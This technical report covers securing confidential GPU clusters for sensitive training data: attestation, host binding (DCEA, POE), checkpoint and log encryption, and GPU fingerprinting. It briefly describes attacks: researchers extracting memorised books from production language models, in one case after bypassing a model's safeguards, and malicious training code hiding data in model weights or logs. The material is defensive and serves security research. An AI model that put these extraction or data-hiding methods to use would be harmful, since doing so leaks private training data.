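Support for several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine is recent. In August 2025 NVIDIA still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine, but the *Release Notes* for its confidential container system now list eight-GPU configurations for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. All the GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU job must place all of them in one virtual machine. If the example cluster used B200s, it would run 64 confidential virtual machines with eight GPUs each. For owners who rent, Tech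 Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

As of August 2025, Hopper's eight-GPU mode also couldn't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine was running. NVIDIA advised users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, so the owner has to schedule restarts during long training runs.

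Traffic between nodes has weaker built-in protection. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on Hopper and Blackwell because the card is outside the protected area. Data going from GPU 137 to a GPU in another node must therefore pass through the bounce buffer into node 18's virtual machine, cross the network, and go through the same steps in reverse.

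The training software itself has to encrypt the gradients it sends between machines over the compute fabric. If an administrator leaves this setting off, the gradients travel in plaintext, even though every processor and GPU still passes attestation. The owner should therefore include the setting in the measured job configuration, so that the key server refuses any job that has encryption turned off.

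Even with NVIDIA's Rubin platform, 512 GPUs would need eight racks, and traffic between racks would still cross a network. Rubin's ConnectX-9 network card can encrypt traffic between GPUs in hardware, but the card also handles the plaintext, so the key-release policy should cover its identity and firmware.

### The cost in training speed

NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal speed refers to inference, which means running a finished model. Training requires much more communication between GPUs. The best recent training measurements come from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, who trained models on one server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off.

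| Hardware | Model | Effect on time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13% longer |
| Eight B200s | Same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer |
| Eight B200s | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 11% longer |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | Average of several older models | 8.68 times as long |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL | 41.6 times as long; 3.03 times after tuning |

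With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day training run takes 34 days. Asad and Grunseid summarize the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 24% result. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, since the arithmetic ran at the same speed. In their tests, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit even without encryption, so they recommend 16-bit for confidential training.

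The much larger figures in the last two rows come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encryption, so those figures are a poor guide to its speed.

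Their analysis of the cause is still useful. To add up their gradients, *n* GPUs arranged in a ring pass pieces around in 2(*n* − 1) steps. Each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another at every step. If training splits the gradients into *k* batches, each GPU performs

4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations for every training step. For GPT-2 XL on four GPUs, *k* was 142, which gives 1,704 operations. Using fewer, larger batches accounts for the improvement from 41.6 to 3.03. Blackwell still has a related problem with small messages. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%, but made short writes to another GPU take about four times as long.

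Neither study measured training across several nodes, which is what the example cluster needs. A rough estimate is possible for the 41-billion-parameter model. Suppose each node holds one copy, divided among its eight GPUs, and all 64 nodes combine their gradients at every step. The gradients take up 82 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 10.25 gigabytes per GPU. In a ring of 64 nodes, each GPU has to send

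2 × (63/64) × 10.25 ≈ 20.2 gigabytes

and receive the same amount. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second through the encrypted buffer. The exchange would therefore take about 2 seconds if both directions ran at full speed together, and 4 seconds if they had to take turns. Their training step took 15.8 seconds, so this would add 13% to 26% unless the software overlapped it with computation. In another of their tests, transfers to the GPU reached only 3.5 gigabytes per second, which would nearly triple the delay. An owner should test a few nodes together before committing to a cluster of 64.

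Loading the training data takes much less bandwidth. At 80 gigabytes per second for the whole cluster, each GPU receives only 0.16 gigabytes per second.

### Caches, checkpoints and logs

Data written from the virtual machine to disk loses the processor's protection, so the training software must encrypt it first. Swap files and crash dumps can contain large parts of the virtual machine's memory, so the temporary key that protects cached training files should also protect them, or the owner can turn off swapping and crash dumps.

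If the owner later uses Rubin hardware to serve the model, they will have another cache to protect. The platform can move intermediate results from users' conversations, which contain information from the prompts, out of GPU memory and into flash storage that many GPUs share. The network hardware can speed up their encryption, but the owner still has to decide which machines get the keys.

Checkpoints, the saved copies of the model and training state that let a job resume after a failure, need keys that last longer. With a common training method, each parameter needs about 14 bytes, so a checkpoint of the 41-billion-parameter model is about 574 gigabytes. The finished weights alone are 82 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Over the cluster's two 100-gigabit-per-second outside connections, a thief could copy the checkpoint in 23 seconds and the weights in a little over 3.

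The virtual machine should therefore encrypt each checkpoint with a new key before sending it to storage. The key server holds this key under the same policy as the data keys, so a replacement node can resume the job after passing attestation. Saving a checkpoint every hour for 30 days would produce 720 checkpoints, or 413 terabytes, so staff will delete most of them. Destroying a checkpoint's key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any forgotten backup, provided no machine has kept the key.

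Logs are easier to overlook because people expect to read them outside the cluster. A program may print a faulty patient record in an error message, or save sample outputs so researchers can judge progress. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, which could otherwise reveal the program's behaviour, but it doesn't control what the program writes to its log.

The owner can allow only a fixed set of numbers out, such as the model's average error at each step, but a malicious program could hide data in them. A log with one 32-bit value for each of 100,000 steps holds 400 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with a 40-terabyte dataset, but it could carry 53 coronavirus genomes, since each has about 30,000 bases and takes 7.5 kilobytes at two bits per base. Rounding the values reduces how much data they can hide but doesn't prevent hiding it. For the most dangerous pathogen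 data, researchers should read logs inside the closed environment, and only reviewed summaries should leave.

The nodes also need limits on where they can send data. A training node has to reach the storage nodes, the key server and the other nodes in its job, but it doesn't need the open internet. The owner should enforce these limits in the network as well as in the approved software, because an attacker who takes over the software can ignore its rules.

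### What the model remembers

A model can carry training data out of an approved machine even if nobody steals a file. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that language models reproduced more training text when the model was larger, the text had appeared more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. The effect of prompt length is a concern for health data because someone who has part of a patient's record might use it to extract the rest.

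In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) later recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The model hadn't memorised most of the other books they tested.

Outsiders can sometimes extract training text from a model even when its weights are private. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues queried four commercial models through their normal interfaces. Without bypassing any safeguards, they recovered about 77% of one book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the whole book after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that controlling the weights isn't enough if outsiders can query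 the model freely.

Famous books appear many times in training data, while a patient's record may appear once, so these results probably overstate the risk to an ordinary record. A model can also store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter from experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If that holds at 41 billion parameters, the model could store about 18 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the 40-terabyte example dataset. Most of the dataset can't be in the weights word for word, but 18 gigabytes is enough for many individual records.

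A dishonest researcher can also deliberately hide data in a model's weights. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that malicious training code could store training data in the least significant bits of the weights with little effect on the model's accuracy. At one bit per weight, a model with 41 billion weights could hold about 5 gigabytes. The owner can defeat this method by rounding the weights or randomising those bits before export, but the researcher could still train the model to memorise chosen records.

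### Keeping control of the weights

The four main remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under the data's key policy | Use of copied weights on unapproved machines | Extraction by people who may query the model | The model can run only on approved machines |
| Export review | Release of a model that fails the tests | Memorised records that the tests miss | Staff time and delay |
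| Differential privacy | Learning much about any one record from the model | Knowledge that many records share | A much less capable model |
| Excluding the data | Memorisation of the excluded records | Later training by someone who has the data | Loss of what the model would have learned |

Putting the weights under the same key policy is the natural first step, since the key server and register already exist. The training job encrypts the finished weights inside the virtual machine, and only an approved machine running approved serving software can get the key. The slowdown is modest with suitable software. NVIDIA measured 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput when running a large model on B300s. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 34% to 39% with unmodified serving software on a single GPU, but under 1% with patched software. The greater drawback is that collaborators can't take a copy of the model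 with them. The owner should also limit and record queries, because of the extraction results above.

If the weights must leave, an export review can test them first. Reviewers prompt the model with the beginnings of training records and check whether it completes them. They can also plant invented records before training and check for those. Suppose the 40 terabytes consist of 400 million records of 100 kilobytes each, and reviewers test 100,000 chosen at random. If the model reproduces none, they can be 95% confident that it would reproduce fewer than about 0.003% of all records under the same test. That still allows up to 12,000 records, and a better prompt might recover more, so reviewers should also target duplicated and unusual records.

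Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether a particular record was in the training data. The training program achieves this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and then adding random noise.

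Google (2025) trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no memorisation in its tests, but said that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so a patient whose history fills 50 sequences gets a much weaker guarantee. A hospital would have to count each patient's whole history as one record, which requires more noise or more patients.

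Differential privacy is a poor fit for hazardous pathogen data. It hides the contribution of any one record, but a model trained with it can still learn patterns that thousands of records share. The danger may come from those patterns, such as which mutations help a virus spread.

Leaving the data out does address that danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The protection may be weaker for models of genomes, since fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences restored some of its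 missing capability.

A hospital that wants to publish a model would probably do best to remove duplicate records and train with differential privacy, if the resulting model is still useful enough. If it isn't, the hospital can keep a more capable model on approved machines and let outside researchers send it queries. For the most hazardous pathogen data, it is safer to leave the data out of training, unless the project exists to study it. In that case, the owner should treat the weights as no less dangerous than the dataset and never let a readable copy leave the approved machines.

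## Tying an attestation to one host and one data centre

A valid attestation shows only that a genuine chip signed the report. Confidential computing also relies on a building that keeps attackers away from the hardware, and the attestation doesn't show that the machine is in such a building. When a check combines reports from several chips, it may not even show that the chips are in the same server.

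### Two genuine machines

Suppose machine A is an approved server in a guarded data centre, and machine B is a server of the same model in an attacker's workshop. Both have genuine processors and can run the approved software. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, B's own report passes and the attacker doesn't need A.

Suppose the key server also requires a quote from the host's TPM, because the data-centre company has certified the TPM in A. The attacker starts the confidential virtual machine on B and relays the TPM's part of the challenge to A. The key server receives a valid processor report from B and a valid quote from A, both with the right nonce. If it checks them separately, it sends the keys to the workshop. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a mix-and-match proxy attack.

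Relaying the whole challenge to A gains the attacker less, because only A can decrypt the data keys that the key server sends back.

The owner of the example cluster has a partial defence, because its register lists an identifier for every host processor. B's report contains B's identifier, so the key server refuses the report. Customers who rent machines usually have no such list, and people further from the hardware have even less information. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a genomics firm that runs its analysis in a rented cloud. The firm knows where its programs run, but the people whose genomes it analyses can't check.

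The register also doesn't help if someone has moved A out of the building, or has copied A's signing key.

### What the chip makers exclude

In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access and under $1,000 of equipment undermined the attestation of Intel's processors and, through it, that of NVIDIA's GPUs, according to SC Media and Rezabek and colleagues.

The chip makers don't claim to protect against such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a statement from 28 October, repeats the company's earlier position that they are out of scope. The research also compromised encrypted data on AMD's processors, and AMD (2025) said the same day that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA likewise doesn't intend its confidential mode to stop sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU.

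None of the three appears to have changed its position since. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that no software update can fix the affected processors. Companies have instead worked on proving who has custody of a machine.

"Out of scope" means that customers must rely on someone to keep attackers, including data-centre staff, away from the server. Researchers who developed a related attack listed rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and the supply chain as possible sources of access, according to SecurityWeek.

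AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. Host software can sometimes infer secrets by observing how a confidential virtual machine behaves. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* classes the techniques in one such study as known and out of scope. A cautious data owner therefore wants evidence about the host's software as well as its location.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to show that a confidential virtual machine and a certified TPM are in the same server. Most of them work at Flashbots, a company that builds trading systems for the Ethereum blockchain and runs services in confidential virtual machines.

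DCEA has two roots of trust. Intel certifies the processor, and the data-centre company certifies the TPM by signing a certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. On a rented server where the tenant installs the host software, the procedure has four steps.

1. The server starts its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, through an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology. This measures the host software into TPM registers 17 and 18. The measurements include the virtual TPM, a program that gives each virtual machine its own simulated TPM.
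2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while registers 17 and 18 hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half, *ak*.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts H(*ak*) into the report that the processor signs. Intel's report has 64 bytes for such data, so this hash fits beside the hash *d* that already ties the report to a key request.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, collects the processor's report and the virtual TPM's quote, and compares them.

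The condition for accepting the server is

accept = *I* and *D* and *N* and *K* and *M*.

Here *I* means that the processor's certificates lead to Intel, and *D* that the TPM's certificates lead to the data-centre company. *N* means that the processor's report and the TPM's quote both cover the fresh nonce. *K* means that the hash in the report matches the key that signed the quote, and *M* that the two sets of measurements agree.

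The last comparison is possible because the processor and the virtual TPM both record how the virtual machine started. For example, the virtual firmware's settings go into TPM registers 1 and 7 and into the first of Intel's runtime registers. The raw values may differ, so the verifier may have to recompute them from the start-up log. The verifier identifies the server by the TPM's certificate, because two servers with the same software produce the same values and a match can't tell them apart.

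In the earlier example, the attacker runs the virtual machine on B. If the virtual machine uses a virtual TPM on B, *D* fails, because the data-centre company never certified B's physical TPM. If it instead puts the hash of A's key in its report, it needs A's virtual TPM to sign the quote. A's key works only under the approved host software, which should accept requests only from virtual machines on A.

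If the approved hypervisor forwarded requests from the network, the attack would work again, so someone has to examine the hypervisor before approving it. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and firmware to be open source for this reason.

DCEA also has a formal security proof, which compares it with an ideal device that always reports truthfully whether it is in the cloud. The proof shows that an attacker who controls the host software can't make the two behave differently. Therefore, if the verifier accepts, the virtual machine and the TPM are on the same physical platform. The proof assumes that the processor and TPM are genuine and their keys intact, that nobody tampered with the server before it arrived, and that the data-centre company issues correct certificates and prevents physical attacks.

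The assumption about keys is the weakest. An attacker could buy an Intel server, extract its signing key at leisure and then sign a false processor report containing any hash. This would satisfy *K* even though the virtual machine was not on A. A list of approved processors limits the damage, because a stolen key can be used to sign valid reports only for the processor it came from. The data owner should therefore check the processor's identifier as well as the five conditions.

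In the simpler version of DCEA, the cloud company runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The check then depends more on the company's honesty, because the company controls both the virtual TPM and its certificates.

Of the five cloud providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google Cloud fully supported both versions. AMD's processors lack the runtime registers that DCEA needs. Arm's design has them, but the researchers knew of no hardware on the market that implements it. They put the whole check at about 0.6 seconds, and their separate measurements for a server with a physical TPM add up to about 1.9 seconds. Either delay is negligible for a 15-minute lease.

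### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named company. The owner usually signs it, or a provisioning service signs on the owner's behalf. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel engineers, defines the format.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains how the identities work. Each processor has a permanent number, and the server generates a second, resettable identity when it first starts. Intel signs a manifest that links the two. The cloud company records the permanent numbers of the processors it buys and endorses the resettable identity of each server it installs. The processor includes this identity in every attestation, so a verifier only has to find an endorsement with the same identity and check who signed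 it.

The verifier would find no endorsement for machine B from a company it trusts. The data owner still has to decide which companies to trust. Bronk and colleagues leave that choice to the verifier's policy and warn that the signer and the named owner may be different organisations.

POE does much the same job as the example cluster's own register, except that the cloud company keeps the list and anyone can check it. It also has the same problem with old entries, because the draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. An endorsement normally remains valid until it expires, and Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years.

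In the example cluster, staff replace about 3.4 servers a year. If they endorsed every server for five years and never reset the ones they removed, about 17 servers outside the building would hold valid endorsements shortly before the first batch expired. With 90-day endorsements, the number would be about one at most. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset whenever a server changes hands. The reset gives the server a new identity, which makes the old endorsement useless. A thief wouldn't reset a stolen server, so its endorsement would remain valid until it expired.

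In the 2026 workshop paper *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data-centre operator could also remove an endorsed server and leave its identity intact. POE doesn't cover the hypervisor either, so a cloud employee could run an altered one on an endorsed server and the endorsement would still match.

POE is not yet ready for routine use. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identities from servers, but extraction is only the start of the process. The Ritual engineer's essay found no equivalent for AMD processors.

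### Google's public register

Google already offers customers a similar service. It publishes a register of the servers that run confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. Before the register opened, the Ritual engineer pointed out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked just like one from a Google data centre.

Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a check in which the verifier takes the platform identifier from the processor's certificate and downloads the matching record from Google. The record gives the server's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. If there is no record, the verifier has no evidence that the server is Google's.

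The second check ties the report to one virtual machine. Google places a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the machine's instance number in the report. The verifier computes the hash from the values it expects and compares the two, so a report from another customer's machine fails. Google's tool gets the expected values from a service available to the virtual machine, but a remote data owner has to get them from its own records.

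The location is approximate. In Google's example, the virtual machine is in zone us-central1-c, but the server's record gives only "us-central1", a region that contains several zones. The date doesn't show that the server is still there, so the customer relies on Google to remove old records.

Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software because it works now, but would prefer POE, which any hosting company could adopt. The other large clouds use their own methods. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Microsoft's Azure signs a certificate for each virtual TPM, which shows that the machine is in Azure. But the processor's own report measures a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's operating system. Amazon's Nitro system puts everything under one signature from Amazon, but it has no comparable memory encryption and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider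 with physical access.

When a hosting company won't endorse its servers, outsiders can endorse them instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance plans a public register linking hardware identities to verified locations, according to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance. So far, people have to inspect each processor in person, and the Ritual engineer doubts that this can be done at scale.

### Binding a GPU to its virtual machine

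DCEA, POE and Google's register all identify the host, but during training the GPUs also hold readable data. The evidence for which virtual machine is using a GPU still comes from the processor's report. Intel offers a combined check of the virtual machine and its GPUs for the H100 and B200, but its result cannot be trusted if the processor's report is false.

The bounce buffer, the common way of moving data, also leaves a gap. The operator's software carries encrypted messages between the virtual machine and the GPU, so in principle it could carry them to a GPU in another server. The register of device identity keys rules out unknown GPUs, but if someone took GPU 137 to a workshop, it would still pass until staff updated the register. Relaying the messages to another location would probably make training very slow, so the owner should investigate a sudden loss of speed.

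TDISP, the standard that can replace the bounce buffer, puts this link under hardware control. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted connection, and the GPU locks its configuration. The virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and measurements, and must accept them before the GPU can read the virtual machine's protected memory. If the host later changes a locked setting, the GPU stops working for that virtual machine until the two repeat the process.

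Support for TDISP has arrived slowly. Intel built its version, TDX Connect, into its Xeon 6 processors. In 2025, Intel expected the supporting software later that year and noted that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell. The Intel (2026) security report promotes TDX Connect as part of its protection for AI, but the server that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 didn't use TDISP. A buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate TDISP on the exact configuration it is selling.

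TDISP binds a GPU to a processor but gives no information about where the two are, so it works best with a method that identifies the host.

| Method | Whom the data owner must trust | Hardware needed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own register | The chip maker and the staff who enrol machines | Any processor with a fixed identifier in its report | Now |
| DCEA | Intel, the TPM's maker and the data-centre company | Intel processor with confidential virtual machines, plus a TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
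| POE | Intel, the signer and the owner's inventory | Intel processor with confidential computing | Draft format and early tools |
| Google's register | Intel and Google | Intel confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud | Now |
| Proof of Cloud register | The chip maker and human witnesses | Processor with a unique hardware identity | Early, with inspection in person |
| TDISP | The makers of the processor and GPU | Support in both chips, the firmware and the drivers | Depends on the configuration |

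An owner who buys AMD hosts can't currently use DCEA, POE or Google's register. This is a modest loss in a cluster the owner controls, because the owner can record the chip ID from AMD's report in its own register. A customer who rents AMD machines from a company it doesn't fully trust has fewer options.

### Guards, seals and inspections

All of these methods depend on someone preventing physical attacks. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control, and staff destroy old storage media. These measures make an attack inside the building much harder, because the attacker has to avoid being noticed while bringing in equipment, opening a running server and leaving.

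The example cluster may be in a rented hall with much weaker security. At a minimum, the owner should keep it in a separate locked room or cage, require two people for any work on an open server, and store camera recordings and entry logs where the hall's staff can't delete them. Each server should have a numbered seal across its case, and the register should record the number. A switch that detects an open case is also useful, but the operator might be able to suppress the alarm if the switch reports through the management controller.

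If inspecting the seals takes two minutes per server, one round of all 68 servers takes about two and a quarter hours, and weekly rounds take about 118 hours a year. With weekly rounds, a seal broken at a random time would go undetected for three and a half days on average. The inspector should come from outside the team that maintains the servers and should vary the day of the inspection.

A broken seal is more serious than a failed firmware check because the attacker may already have copied a signing key. Putting on a new seal doesn't undo that. The owner should suspend the server, inspect it and assume the attacker has read every file the server had keys for. If the server passes inspection, a factory reset on Intel hardware gives it a new identity, and the owner can then reject the old one. If the owner can't rule out a hidden device, it should scrap the server.

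The key server can also help detect a copied key. If node 18 appears to request two leases at once from different network addresses, one of the requests may come from an impostor. The key server should accept requests only from the cluster's own network, so that a thief with a copied key also needs access to that network.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could certify servers on a company's own premises by combining attestation with tamper-evident cases and intrusion records. They compare this to Apple's programme of photographing, sealing and rechecking its AI servers. For a hospital or laboratory that shares a cluster with partners, the authority's certification could replace the cloud company's signature.

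### Which attackers each combination stops

The table ranks the combinations from the least protection to the most. Each row includes the measures above it.

| Combination | Attackers it stops | Attackers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU reports, checked only for genuineness | Outsiders without suitable hardware | Anyone who runs the approved software on their own genuine machine |
| A check of identities against the owner's register, POE or Google's register | An operator who substitutes an unknown machine | A thief with an enrolled server, or an operator who exploits the hypervisor |
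| DCEA | An operator who alters the host software | Anyone who can attack the hardware inside the building |
| Guarded rooms, seals and inspections | Most thieves and lone technicians | A data-centre company acting as a whole, or a state |

The second row is enough for most medical data in a large commercial cloud. The provider has more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from one hospital's records, and a lone employee would have to get past the guards. For the most dangerous pathogen data, the owner should use all four rows and run the cluster in its own building.

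No combination stops a researcher with permission to use the data.

The threat from states is harder to assess. The Ritual engineer argues that a secret legal order is a less visible threat than a break-in, and cites more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023. That figure overstates the danger here, because those letters can demand only certain kinds of records, not a chip's signing keys. But a state may have other powers over both the cloud company and the chip maker. The engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors. If so, a state that could compel both the cloud company and the chip maker could defeat every measure in the table.

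POE, Google's register and DCEA all rely on the honesty of the company that physically holds the machines, because it employs the guards, keeps the inventory and signs the endorsements. A data owner that does not trust the company would need its own inspectors in the building.

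## Recognising a chip by its physical behaviour

A device identity key identifies a GPU only as long as nobody else has a copy of it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. They propose recognising the chip instead by slight variations in its transistors and wires, which differ even between chips of the same design and which the manufacturer cannot control. They told apart 24 GPUs of one data-centre model this way, but a government register might hold 100,000 chips, and some of their owners would try to fool it.

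### What a fingerprint has to do

A physical fingerprint is a pattern in a chip's behaviour, caused by manufacturing variation, that a verifier can record and recognise later. With a physical unclonable function (PUF), the verifier sends a challenge *c* and the chip returns a response *f*(*c*), where *f* depends on the chip's irregularities. *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) dates the idea to 2002, when Pappu and colleagues built a device that used random optical speckle patterns.

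At enrolment, the verifier sends the chip a set of challenges and stores the responses. Later it repeats one of the challenges and compares the new response with the stored one. This works only if the responses meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on one chip | The same challenge gets nearly the same response, even years later | The verifier rejects genuine chips |
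| Different between chips | Two chips give clearly different responses to the same challenge | One chip passes for another |
| Different for each challenge | An old response doesn't answer a new challenge | An attacker replays a recording |
| Hard to predict without the chip | Nobody can compute a new response, even from many old ones | An attacker replaces the chip with a simulation |

The ISO/IEC standard for PUFs, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), sets similar requirements under names such as steadiness, uniqueness and mathematical unclonability, and adds tamper-resistance.

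Researchers call a PUF "weak" if it has only one challenge or very few, and "strong" if it has too many for an attacker to record them all. A weak PUF can supply a secret key inside the chip, but it's a poor way to authenticate a chip remotely, because anyone who has seen the response can repeat it. *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, by Herder, Yu and colleagues, describes strong PUFs as a way to authenticate devices.

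### Early fingerprints from GPUs

By 2015, GPUs contained a usable weak PUF that nobody had designed. Each cell of static memory (SRAM) settles at 0 or 1 when powered on, and small manufacturing differences make many cells settle at the same value nearly every time. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read about 490 kilobytes of this start-up pattern from each GPU on NVIDIA's GTX 295 graphics cards. About 5% of the bits differed between restarts of the same GPU, compared with 40% to 60% between different GPUs.

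The method soon stopped working. A newer NVIDIA driver appeared to clear much of the memory before the pattern could be read, and the researchers couldn't read the pattern on a newer card at all. They also pointed out that an attacker who can read the pattern can impersonate the machine.

Later methods measured speed instead. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed that a website could identify a visitor's GPU by giving its processing units small drawing tasks and timing them. Among ten desktop computers with the same NVIDIA GTX 1650, the method identified the right one 95.8% of the time. To check that the signal came from the chip, the researchers swapped the processors, with their built-in graphics, between two other computers, and the timing fingerprints moved with the processors.

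### Threads racing for a counter

Tee and Happel use a method from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025). A GPU runs many small tasks, called threads, at the same time. When several threads try to read a shared counter and add one to it, the hardware handles them one at a time, so each thread gets a different number. The numbers show the order in which the threads arrived, which varies from chip to chip because of tiny differences in delay.

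Tee and Happel changed the race to get a clearer signal. The GPU they tested, NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chip, has 132 streaming multiprocessors, each of which runs its own group of threads. In every round, one thread from each multiprocessor waits briefly and then tries to access the counter. The program runs many rounds, synchronises the GPU at intervals, and joins the results into one long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint.

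The challenge is a random number called a seed. It determines which thread runs on each multiprocessor and how long it waits, so a new seed sets up a different race. The verifier compares two fingerprints *x* and *y* by adding up the differences between their entries:

*D*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|.

The test used 24 rented H200s. Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, which made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, Tee and Happel put eight runs in the register and kept two for testing. They then found the registered fingerprint closest to each test run.

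| Test | Correct GPU | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The second run helps because the same GPU occasionally produces an unusual fingerprint. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, which meets the third requirement.

The confidence intervals match those for six errors in 480 independent tests and none in 240, but these tests were not independent because they reused the same 24 GPUs. The intervals are therefore informative about further runs on those GPUs, but much less so about other H200s. Tee and Happel also report no test like the 2022 processor swap, so some of the pattern could come from the server or its driver.

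### Maps of memory delay

Alpay and Alpay's method for recognising rented GPUs needs no vendor key. They measure how long each multiprocessor waits for data from different parts of memory, which depends partly on how far the data travels across the chip. The results form a table with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each memory location.

They kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and recorded 358 of these maps. Every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first, and the typical delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. This is good evidence that the maps are stable over six hours.

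The evidence that the maps differ between chips is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, and their classifier assigned every multiprocessor's row of delays to the right GPU. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so counting the multiprocessors would also have distinguished them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they didn't show they could tell apart chips of the same model, and they cite earlier work for that.

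A companion paper, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), makes a better comparison, between two data-centre GPUs of the same model, the L40. Their average delays differed by just 0.28 cycles out of about 278, but their delay maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the two chips apart every time.

Alpay and Başaran suspect that part of the difference comes from which multiprocessors the factory disabled. An L40 chip has 144, of which 142 are active. There are

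144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

ways to disable two of them, or only 72 if the factory has to disable them in fixed pairs. If this were the whole explanation, a register of 100,000 L40s would contain about ten chips for each pattern at best. Other manufacturing differences probably add more variety, but two chips can't show how much.

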